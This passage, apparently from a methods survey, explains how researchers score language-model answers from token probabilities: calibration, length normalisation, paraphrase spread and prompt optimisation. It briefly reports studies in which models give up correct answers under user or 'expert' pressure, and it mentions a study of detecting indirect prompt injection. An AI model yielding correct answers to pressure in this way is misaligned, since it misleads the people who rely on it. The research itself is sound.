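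A vocabulary can have separate tokens for "True", "true" and "TRUE", with and without a leading space. Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, group such tokens but average their logits instead of adding their probabilities. Averaging gives equal weight to the usual spelling and one the model almost never uses. If "True" has a logit of 10 and "TRUE" has a logit of 0, the average is 5, even though including "TRUE" can only raise the word's probability. This may do little harm in their method, which feeds the averages from many layers to a trained classifier, but an averaged logit is not a substitute for the probability of an answer.

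### Competition between wordings

A candidate's score leaves out any probability the model gives to unlisted wordings of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In their main example, a question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is right but not on the list, and rank "puddle" above "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 also correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A.".

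Adding up the wordings would solve this if anyone could list them all. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, instead worked out when the missing ones can't matter. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the top two candidates and $m$ the unmatched mass, meaning the probability that falls outside all the candidates. Even if all of $m$ belonged to the second candidate, the ranking would stay the same as long as

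$$m < p_1 - p_2$$

With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the unmatched mass is 0.10, so "puddle" could reach at most 0.45 and could not overtake "whirlpool bath". In the whale example, the unmatched mass is 0.495 and the gap is only 0.047, so the unmatched mass could change which candidate leads. Much of it probably goes to words such as "animal", which favour neither candidate, but the researcher would have to follow more branches before concluding that "mammal" leads.

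Researchers can also reduce the unmatched mass by labelling the options with letters in the prompt and comparing the letters' probabilities. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, used this method to study whether models detect malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. They inserted two opposite statements, labelled A and B, at the start of each model's reasoning, and added up the probabilities of each letter's token variants. In an audit of 128 pairs of statements, the two letters held nearly all the probability in seven of the eight models. Their combined probability averaged 0.990 in Kimi-K3, the largest model. In Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest, it averaged 0.924, and only 35% of readings exceeded 0.95. An unmatched mass of 0.076 could overturn a narrow split between the letters, but not one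 of 0.60 to 0.324.

A model can put nearly all its probability on the candidate answers without having understood the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing models the answer options from MMLU without the question raised the probability on those options from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more points, but raised accuracy by 12. The model gets the form of an answer mostly from the options. Models can also favour a letter regardless of what it stands for, so Dong and colleagues asked each question twice, with the statements swapped, and averaged the results.

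### Long answers

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score lower. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) gives the example of "moves", which is one token, and "stays still", which is three. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the answer's length:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

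The length $|y|$ can be measured in tokens, characters or bytes. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests for Italian, describes the version in the lm-evaluation-harness software, which divides by the number of bytes. For most English text, this is nearly the same as dividing by the number of characters.

The raw product of an answer's token probabilities is the correct probability of that exact text, but it is a misleading measure of the probability of the idea, because a long phrase usually competes with more paraphrases. Length normalisation corrects for this only roughly and can introduce its own errors. Suppose the model splits "cetacean" into three tokens, giving the first a probability of 0.01 after the whale stem and the other two a probability of 1. The whole word then has a probability of 0.01, but the two certain tokens raise its average log-probability per token to −1.54, which is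 higher than the −1.61 for "fish" at 0.20.

Dividing by the number of characters avoids that mistake but creates another. In the example, "fish" and "mammal" are single tokens with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.12. Their scores per character are −0.40 and −0.35, so "mammal" now wins. It is the correct answer, but it wins only because it is two letters longer.

Dividing by characters has done fairly well in recent tests. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that it often worked better than dividing by tokens on the commonsense tests HellaSwag and PIQA, but that the pattern was not universal. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored 26 small models throughout their training. They checked whether the scores rose with training, were clearly distinguishable from chance and ranked the models consistently. When only the scoring method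 differed, dividing by characters won 55% of comparisons against raw log-probabilities and the neutral-context correction described below.

### Dividing by a neutral context

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, which compares an answer's probability after the stem with its probability in a neutral context:

$$s(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

The neutral context is usually the end of the prompt without the part that matters, such as "because" instead of "The bar closed because". For the whale stem, it could be "It is a kind of". If "fish" had a probability of 0.10 in that context and "mammal" 0.02, mentioning whales would have made "fish" about twice as likely and "mammal" about 14 times as likely.

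This score measures how much the stem raises an answer's probability, which can be very different from how probable the answer is. If the probability of "cetacean" rises a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01, "cetacean" easily beats "mammal". Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the score also penalises popular answers, because a word that answers many questions has a high probability even without a question. The score also may not pick the same answer as adding up the probabilities of all the synonyms would.

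On GPT-2 and GPT-3, the neutral-context correction had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 86.7% of the test sets, depending on model size. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%, while length normalisation reached 44%. It failed on three test sets. On HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues, it scored 54%, against 77% for length normalisation. The wrong continuations are often strange in themselves, and dividing by the neutral probability removes that clue. On ARC-Easy, another science test, raw probability worked best because the right answers were often stock phrases that were likely even without the question. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, the best method ignored the question, probably because the questions were too hard for those models.

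Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains to removing competition between wordings, and they tested this by reversing questions about cause and effect. The original questions compare answers such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed questions put each cause first and score the same words, "the bar closed", so there are no different wordings to compete. If competition were the main problem, raw probabilities should have been clearly more accurate on the reversed questions. Accuracy rose in only four of the eight models and fell in three, including the largest GPT-3, where it dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%. The correction had raised that model's accuracy to 89.2% on the original questions. Reversing a sentence can make it less natural, which may hide some of the benefit, but the test is still fairly weak evidence that competition explains the gains.

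Later tests have been less favourable to the correction. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that it always helped when the prompt left out the answer options, but generally lowered accuracy for the strongest instruction-tuned models of the time, which needed to see the options to do well. Qian and colleagues found that the correction beat the alternatives at separating scores from chance in 66% of comparisons in models with 2 billion parameters, but in 17% in three models with 7 to 9 billion. In the smaller models, its scores were also the least likely to rise steadily with training. Three larger models are too few to settle the matter, and Qian and colleagues call the difference between the two sizes suggestive.

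The neutral context also has to match the format of the prompt. *Consistency Without Alignment* first estimated neutral probabilities without listing any options, and later rejected this as a mistake. The probability of an option depended on how many others were listed with it, so one set of neutral probabilities couldn't work for questions with three, four and six options.

### Margins and offsets

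With two candidates, the simplest way to report a readout is the margin, the logit of one answer token minus the logit of the other. This equals the log of their probability ratio. Using first tokens only, the margin of "mammal" over "fish" is $\ln(0.12/0.20) = -0.51$, while the same log ratio for the summed totals is +0.19. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) distinguishes the sign of a margin, which gives the order of the two answers, from its size, which gives the strength of the preference. An accuracy score uses only the sign, so it doesn't measure that strength.

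Margins also make different items easier to compare, because a shift shared by all the candidates cancels. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, makes this argument but warns that researchers still have to test whether the margin measures confidence well. A margin doesn't show the unmatched mass, however. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 give the same margin as 0.0003 and 0.0001, though in the second case the model was almost certain to write something else.

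If a model leans towards one answer word regardless of the item, every margin shifts by a similar amount. The offset is how far the average margin over a balanced set of items lies from zero, the point where the chosen answer flips. In this invented example, the margin is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false":

| Statement | Margin | Margin minus offset |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | 3.0 | 1.3 |
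| Salmon are fish | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Whales are fish | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Salmon are mammals | 0.4 | −1.3 |

The offset is 1.7. Every raw margin is positive, so the model labels all four statements true and gets half of them right, the same as guessing. But both true statements have higher margins than both false ones, so the AUC is 1, and subtracting the offset makes every answer right. This correction needs a balanced set, because if most of the statements were true, a high average margin could just reflect correct answers.

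In *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative. With one prompt, it gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews. Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68, a margin of 0.75 instead of zero, gave an accuracy of 94%.

### Correcting the offset with an empty input

Finding an offset directly takes a balanced set of labelled items. Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating the lean without any labels, by replacing the item with a content-free input such as "N/A". After two example reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being "Positive". Their correction divides each candidate's probability by its probability after the content-free input and rescales the results to add up to 1:

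$$q_i = \frac{p_i / p_i^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_j p_j / p_j^{\text{empty}}}$$

A review that scored 0.60 for "Positive" would drop to 0.48, and the label would flip. With two candidates, this amounts to subtracting the margin for "N/A", here 0.48, from every other margin. The neutral-context correction uses the same division but usually keeps only the end of the prompt. The "N/A" correction keeps the whole prompt and blanks out the item, because the lean depends on the examples, their order and the wording.

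The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also tried it on LAMA's incomplete sentences, using inputs such as "N/A was born in". The largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 30.1% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With four or eight examples, the correction made almost no difference.

The content-free input can itself bias the model towards one answer. On one sentiment test, accuracy was 79.4% with "the man." as the input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 69.1% with "the", compared with 66.5% without correction. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a worse problem in tasks that ask whether one text follows from another. If "N/A" replaces both texts, the model leans towards saying that the second follows from the first, because they are identical. Subtracting that lean would add a bias instead of removing one.

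*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies the method separately to each order of the labels, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it to labels of several tokens, which earlier versions mostly didn't handle. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) observes that these corrections all compare the log-odds of the labels with a reference point, which can come from an empty input, random words on the same subject, or the average over the test items. If the test items are balanced across the labels, the average equals the offset. If 90% of the reviews really are positive, subtracting the average also removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

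### When the scoring rule changes the result

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show how much the choice of rule can matter. They compressed small models by storing their parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, and measured the change in accuracy at telling correct answers from made-up ones. For SmolLM2-1.7B, on the same 2,000 items, the results were:

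| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Answer text, average log-probability | +9.8 |
| Answer text, summed log-probability | +0.8 |
| Letters, original order | −13.6 |
| Letters, average of two orders | −7.3 |

All the changes except +0.8 were statistically significant, so the choice of scoring rule would determine whether a researcher reported that compression helped or did serious harm. Across the models tested, the effects measured with answer texts and with letters had a correlation of only 0.10, although noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. Abbas and colleagues explain that a scoring error that stays the same before and after compression can shrink a real effect but not reverse it, whereas an error that changes with compression, such as a growing preference for one position in the list, can reverse it. The same applies to comparing a base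 model with its post-trained version, since a change in preference for certain words or letters could look like a change in belief.

The rules can also select different answers to the same question. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, three scoring rules selected the same option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. The researchers picked the neutral-context correction as their main rule in advance and state that they didn't choose it for its results.

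Benchmark developers often choose scoring rules by their results. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw log-probabilities for one test of grammar, character length for five other tests and the neutral-context correction for three more, mostly following a published standard. According to Qian and colleagues, the standard's settings were chosen by convention and by the accuracy they gave. Choosing by accuracy is reasonable for measuring how well a model can do, but circular for measuring what it believes. If a researcher tries several rules on the whale stem and keeps the one that favours "mammal", the result partly reflects the researcher's knowledge of whales. It's safer to fix the rule beforehand and report whether the other rules agree.

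### What researchers can read in late 2026

With an open-weight model, a researcher can carry out every step of the procedure, reading the whole distribution after any text, following any branch and measuring the unmatched mass exactly. The main obstacle is the model's size. Dong and colleagues worked with open models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters, and for their A/B readings they requested only the 200 most probable tokens. If a candidate is missing from such a list, its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed, but its exact value is unknown.

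Researchers can read token probabilities from only some commercial models. Chen and colleagues could read them from GPT-4o for their study of financial news, but *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical understanding, describes GPT-5's probabilities as "not directly accessible". Its researchers instead asked GPT-5 which of two sentences was more likely. The reply is a stated answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the probabilities they calculated for other models.

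A service that hides its probabilities may still let users change the logits. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses an OpenAI setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit. To test whether A has at least 80% of the probability that A and B share, the researcher adds 50 to both letters' logits, which in practice rules out every other token, and then subtracts $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ from A's. If the model always outputs its top token, it will answer A only if A's share is at least 0.8. Ten tests, each halving the remaining range, would determine the share to within about 0.001.

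Nazir and colleagues' method needed the service to report the log-probability of the top token, while this one works from the generated letter alone. But it recovers only how A and B split the probability between them. Adding 50 to both letters' logits removes the probability on other tokens, so the result would be the same whether A and B had originally held 99% of the probability or almost none.

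## Varying the wording

After fixing a scoring rule, researchers still have to choose a stem. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) used three stems to test whether BERT could identify the developer of DirectX, a set of Microsoft programming tools. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT gave "Intel" a probability of about 0.35 and "Microsoft" 0.11. After "DirectX is created by", "Microsoft" was barely ahead, at 0.11 to 0.10. When the blank came first, before "released the DirectX", "Microsoft" led with 0.17 and "Intel" was not in the top five.

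Someone who tried only the first stem would report that BERT gets this fact wrong. Running the stem again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same model gives the same probabilities for the same text. Repeated runs of one stem therefore count as a single observation, which mixes the effect of the claim with the effect of the wording. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same distinction for model testing in general, between repeating a prompt, which checks the computation, and changing it, which is the only way to check the measurement.

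### Four ways to change a stem

A paraphrase makes the same claim in other words, such as "Whales are a type of" for "A whale is a kind of". A stable belief should stay the same under both wordings, but it is hard to know whether two stems make the same claim. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how wording affects models that grade text, checks that its rewordings allow the same answers, that none swaps yes and no, and that no two are nearly identical. It still assumes that the rewordings mean the same thing. The grammar of an incomplete sentence also affects which form of a word can come next. "Whales are" calls for "mammals" and "A whale is a" calls for "mammal", so the list of surface forms has to change with the stem.

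Changing the capital letters, colons, spaces or line breaks in a text doesn't change its meaning, so a stable belief should survive these formatting changes too. Surviving them is weak evidence of a stable belief, though, because the words stay the same.

A change to the earlier sentences should alter the readout only if those sentences bear on the answer. A remark about the weather before the whale stem shouldn't matter. "Whales breathe air and nurse their young" is evidence, and a model in any doubt should give "mammal" a higher probability after reading it. "Whales are mammals" states the answer, so the readout then mostly measures copying. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, put a retrieved paragraph before each LAMA stem, and BERT's accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. Accuracy rose from 35% to 64% where the paragraph contained the answer, and fell from 25%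 to 23% where it didn't.

Changing the implied speaker or genre can change the correct completion. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, declares that the whale is a fish, so a model that predicts the text well should prefer "fish" to "mammal" after "Ishmael insists that the whale is a". Stems with different speakers therefore don't belong in the same average. But every stem implies some speaker, so even a careful paraphrase may change the genre a little. For example, "A whale is a kind of" sounds like a children's book, and "Whales belong to the group of animals called" sounds like a school textbook.

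(Negating the stem is a different kind of test, because the right completion should then change.)

### Scoring a set of stems

As with the scoring rule, the first step is to settle on the stems before looking at any results. Otherwise, it's tempting to dismiss stems that produce the wrong answer as badly worded. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), which studies how models give up factual answers under pressure, is a good example. Two people each wrote six versions of the pressure, and the researchers finalized all twelve before any model had responded.

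The researcher then scores every stem by the same rule and takes the log-odds, the same log ratio as the margin but calculated from each candidate's summed probability. In this invented example, the first row repeats the totals for the original whale stem:

| Stem | Mammal | Fish | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whale is a kind of | 0.276 | 0.229 | +0.19 |
| Whales are a type of | 0.360 | 0.120 | +1.10 |
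| Whales belong to the group of animals called | 0.600 | 0.060 | +2.30 |
| The whale is a | 0.100 | 0.150 | −0.41 |
| A whale is a sort of | 0.120 | 0.200 | −0.51 |

Three numbers summarise the set:

- The mean log-odds is +0.53, which favours "mammal" by about 1.7 to 1.
- The standard deviation is 1.18, and the values run from −0.51 to +2.30.
- The leading candidate changes to "fish" on two stems out of five, or 40%.

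The mean modestly favors "mammal", but the result is not clear. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of stems, is 0.53, as large as the mean itself. The mean also falls to 0.09 without the textbook-sounding stem. More stems would help if they differed, but ten near-copies of "A whale is a kind of" would add little to the original.

Jiang and colleagues combined stems by averaging each candidate's log-probability, which is the same as averaging the log-odds when there are two candidates. They found that this worked better than averaging the probabilities, and they suggest that it helps by penalising an answer that is very unlikely after any one stem. But if "mammal" gets a probability of 0.0001 after one stem because it doesn't fit grammatically, that stem can outweigh all the others.

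Researchers can also use the spread across paraphrases to judge the effects of other changes to a prompt. Suppose that adding a sentence about whales' lungs raises the log-odds by 0.5. That is less than half the standard deviation in the table, so a harmless rewording could easily have done as much. *Compared to What?* (2026) applied this kind of check to targeted changes in prompts. Of 14 effects that stood out from the variation between repeated samples, 12 did not stand out from the variation between ordinary paraphrases. The two tests used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop from 14 to 2.

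The report should include the stems themselves. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, the minimum that a study should publish includes the exact template, the number of variants and the rule for combining them.

### Early measurements: facts and formats

To find better stems for the 41 LAMA relations, Jiang and colleagues extracted some from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object, and made others by translating a stem into German and back. With the original handwritten stems, the smaller BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Choosing the best single stem for each relation, using separate training facts, raised this to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of stems raised it to 39.6%. Counting a fact as right if any stem produced it gave 52.6%, but that figure is inflated, because with dozens of stems per relation some right answers will come from luck.

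Very small changes in wording had large effects. Replacing "in" with "at" in "plays in [Y] position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points. "Is a type of" scored 22.7 points higher than "is a subclass of", probably because few people write "subclass". A study that used only the technical wording could therefore have badly underestimated what BERT had learned about categories, which the whale stem also tests.

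*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) measures how often a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. The researchers assembled 328 stems for 38 relations, about nine for each, and had graduate students check a sample of the paraphrases. For each fact, they compared every pair of stems and counted how often the model ranked the same candidate first for both. In the whale table, three stems favour "mammal" and two favour "fish", so four of the ten pairs agree and the consistency is 40%. The best model, the larger BERT, scored 61.1% over the 31 relations where each subject has only one right answer. The researchers made consistency easier by limiting the model's choices to the possible answers for each relation.

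BERT got 48.1% of the facts right with the original stem, 65.7% with at least one stem, and 29.5% with all of them. Which figure measures what BERT knows depends on whether knowing a fact means being able to produce it once or however someone asks.

Formatting also matters. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks, keeping the instructions and worked examples the same. They mostly read the models' answers from probabilities, taking the valid answer with the highest one. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

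Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity to format. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. When one beat the other by at least two points in one format, it lost by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. They therefore recommend reporting the range of results across plausible formats.

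### Newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how serious the problem still is, and much of the disagreement comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer freely and another model judged whether it was right, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that models are steadier than earlier studies suggested, and that rigid scoring had missed correct answers worded in unexpected ways.

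In this comparison, the logit readout was less stable than the models' written answers. A template that changes how the model begins its reply can move probability away from the listed candidates without changing the answer the model would go on to give. The unmatched mass would help to show this shift. The written answers also varied somewhat. When people marked a sample of them, 73% of questions had the same verdict under all twelve templates.

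*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) describes a similar confusion in generated answers. When the prompt asked for JSON, a structured data format, Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with a formatting mark that the scoring software couldn't handle. Its accuracy in that format was 0.7%, which is almost no evidence of what it knew. The low score made Phi-4 look extremely sensitive to formatting, while Qwen-2.5-72B was nearly unaffected.

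Fixed answer letters avoid most of that trouble, but wording effects remain. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, gave 18 open models 16,637 multiple-choice questions about facts from Wikidata, each with seven neutral wordings of the instructions. Asking for a concise answer lowered the accuracy of one Qwen2.5 model by 26.5 points and raised that of an IBM Granite model by 14.8. At most 145 replies per model lacked a valid choice, so unreadable output can't explain differences that large. The models are fairly small, so the effects may be weaker in the leading commercial ones.

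Chetvergov and colleagues also added a false hint or a sentence in which a supposed expert insisted on a wrong option. Whichever did more damage to a given model overturned between 9% and 79% of its right answers. Most of the changed answers moved to something other than the expert's option, such as "I don't know", "No correct option" or a different wrong choice, so they don't show that the models believed the expert. Under pressure from the expert, Meta's Llama 3 8B lost 72% of its right answers but switched to the expert's option less than 1% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues say explicitly that a correct letter isn't evidence of belief, and losing it doesn't seem to be good evidence of disbelief either.

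How suggestible a model looks also depends on the wording of the pressure. *Knowledge After Collapse* tested three small models with the researchers' standard script and twelve new versions of it. On average, the models abandoned their answers 13, 22 and 29 percentage points less often with the new versions than with the standard script. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual versions ranged from 22 points below the script to 8 points above it. The samples were small, at 23 to 37 questions per model, but every model abandoned its answers less often with both writers' versions.

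Some measurements change little with the wording. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether 36 models recognised 136 named entities, and four wordings gave overall recognition rates between 0.50 and 0.53. But an overall rate can hide changes for individual names, because gains and losses cancel out. A small spread also doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy across five templates was at most 5.2 points, but changing the templates from descriptions to questions reversed which of two versions of a model scored higher.

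*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the most direct recent test of readouts, compared the probabilities that models gave to the same choices under different paraphrases. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except one base version of Qwen, for which it exceeded 0.7. A model's probabilities can change considerably while its top answer stays the same, so a study that reports probabilities needs more evidence of stability than one that reports only the top answer.

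### Stems that supply the answer

If some stems work badly, researchers can search for others that work well, but they may find a stem that produces the right answers whether or not the model has the information.

Cao and colleagues found cases where this had clearly happened. For the relation between people and the cities where they worked, BERT got 11% of the facts right with "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in", a stem from the collection of Jiang and colleagues. For citizenship, it got 44% right with "returned to" and none with the handwritten stem. The successful stems led BERT towards cities and countries that happened to be common answers in the test, but they didn't express the relation better.

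To check this, Cao and colleagues hid the subject, so that BERT's input was the equivalent of "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution BERT gave when the names were included. They also built a new set of facts in which every answer to a relation was equally common. BERT gave much the same answers as before, and its accuracy with the handwritten stems fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

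Putting worked examples before the stem raised accuracy to 36%, mainly by showing BERT what type of answer to give, such as a city or a religion. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer rose in rank about as often as it fell.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a stem with vectors and adjusts those vectors until the model gives the right answers to a set of training facts. On new facts it scored 48.6%, against 31.1% for handwritten stems. As an even stricter control, they ran the same search on an untrained copy of BERT with random parameters. The optimised stems still got about 20% of the facts right.

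A network like that can't have stored anyone's native language. But French was the answer for 60% of the people in that part of the test, so a stem that always produces "French" is right 60% of the time. Subtler patterns also helped. A simple classifier that used only the words in the subjects' names, without a language model, got 24.6% of the facts right.

Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that such methods could predict from the ones they couldn't:

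| Stem | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Optimisation gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. Some of the gain on the hard facts is probably real recall that the handwritten stems had failed to elicit, though the researchers warn that these facts could contain patterns their controls missed. The search also added a good deal of information that did not come from BERT.

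Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of people whom BERT called a bishop from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share in the test was 27.3%. A reader couldn't tell from the two stems which one was biased, or in which direction. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, says that a successful paraphrase may resemble the training text more closely, which would make it a fairer way to reach the information. The accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a paraphrase succeeds for that reason or because it fits the test's answers.

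The practical remedy is to run every stem with other subjects. Suppose "Salmon belong to the group of animals called" gives log-odds of +2.10 for "mammal". The whale version gave +2.30, so naming whales instead of salmon added only 0.20, and the stem that looked best in the table provides almost no evidence about whales. Suppose also that "A salmon is a sort of" gives −2.51. The whale version gave −0.51, so naming whales raised the log-odds by 2.00, even though "fish" stayed ahead. Dropping the stems that gave the wrong answer would have kept the first stem and removed the second, which provides stronger evidence.

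### Reading the spread

Low variation is evidence that a result doesn't depend on the wordings tried. It doesn't show that the answer is right, or that the model has any information about the subject. Always naming the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent, but was right 23% of the time in Elazar and colleagues' test. When they trained BERT to give matching answers to paraphrases without also training it to predict the correct words, consistency rose from 58% to 81% and accuracy fell from 46% to 17%.

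A model's answer can also be stable because it has memorised a phrase. It will finish "To be or not to" with "be" whether the phrase appears in capitals, after a colon or in the middle of a letter, and this doesn't tell us what the model believes. "Whales are mammals" is nearly a stock phrase too. If all the stems stay close to it, their agreement may reflect familiar wording, so the set needs some stems that express the claim in a less familiar way.

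It is unclear how much of the stability in real tests comes from familiar text. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with 7 billion parameters scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on reworded science questions than on the originals. The models may have memorised the originals, or the rewording may have made some questions less clear. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* compared text from the models' training data with newer text, and found that paraphrase consistency was no higher for the training text. However, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) links stable answers to familiar statements, and measures familiarity by the next-token probabilities of the words in them. If that link holds generally, a statement's probability may be both high and stable because the statement appeared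 often in training, so high probability and stability shouldn't count as independent evidence for a belief.

When results vary widely across stems, no single stem can represent the model, and a claim based on one should be restated as a range. High variation doesn't show that the model lacks the information. The larger BERT got many facts right with some stems and wrong with others, and a stem can fail because of its grammar, its implied speaker or an incomplete list of surface forms. Where the log-odds lie matters as well as how much they vary. Log-odds from +3 to +7 vary more than those in the whale table, but "mammal" leads every time. Log-odds between −0.2 and +0.2 hardly vary, yet the winner changes. The first model clearly prefers "mammal", though by an uncertain amount. The second has no real preference, which a researcher would miss by reporting only how often the answer flips.

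## Completing a sentence compared with answering a question

Instead of rewording a stem for the model to complete, a researcher could ask "Is a whale a mammal or a fish?" and treat the stated answer as evidence of what the model believes. The two methods often give different results. Some researchers take this as a sign that models can't report or use everything they know. Others argue that completing a sentence and answering a question are different tasks, so there is no reason to expect the probabilities to match.

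### The keys to the cabinet

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) is the classic comparison of logit readouts taken after an unfinished sentence with those taken after a question. Its example is the stem "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", to agree with "keys", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer "is". The direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the stem. The other method quotes the stem, asks "What word is most likely to come next?" and compares the probabilities of the same two words as answers.

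Hu and Levy tested six models that are now old: three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. They set four tasks:

| Task | Example | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | 606 texts | Log-probability of the actual word |
| Choose between two words | The archer released the "arrow" or "interview" | 395 pairs | Accuracy |
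| Judge one sentence | Is "Every child have studied" good English? | 735 pairs | Accuracy |
| Compare two sentences | "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" | The same pairs | Accuracy |

For each task they wrote three kinds of question. The simplest kept the sentence as close as possible to the place where the model had to answer. Another addressed the model as a writing assistant and gave it an instruction. The most complex put the question after the sentence, so more text separated the sentence from the answer.

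The direct method did at least as well as the questions in nearly every comparison. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when it received an instruction, and the GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well with the most complex question when choosing between two words. Models that beat chance answered more accurately when the question showed both sentences than when it showed only one.

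Hu and Levy then checked whether the methods agreed on individual items by correlating the log-probability differences that each produced. The correlation generally weakened as the question became less like plain completion. They concluded that a wrong answer to a question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The model may have the information in its probabilities but fail to use it when answering a question.

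In one small follow-up on Mandarin sentence comparisons, a GPT-3.5 model got about 60% right by the direct method and 80% with questions. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text in its prompt before it can score a Chinese sentence, which only the question method provides.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains why pairs like these suit the direct method. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely its message is and on whether it is grammatical. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" have the same message, so the difference between their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. "Whales are mammals" and "Whales are fish" have different messages, and the researcher wants to know which one the model takes to be true. What people write also largely determines what is good English,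 but not what is true about whales. The direct method's success with grammar is therefore only weak support for using it to measure beliefs.

### Newer and larger models

The advantage of the direct method depends partly on the size of the model. According to Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Hu and Frank found in 2024 that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable. They attributed the advantage to the extra work of answering a question about language. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that asking questions can work slightly better than the direct method in large enough models.

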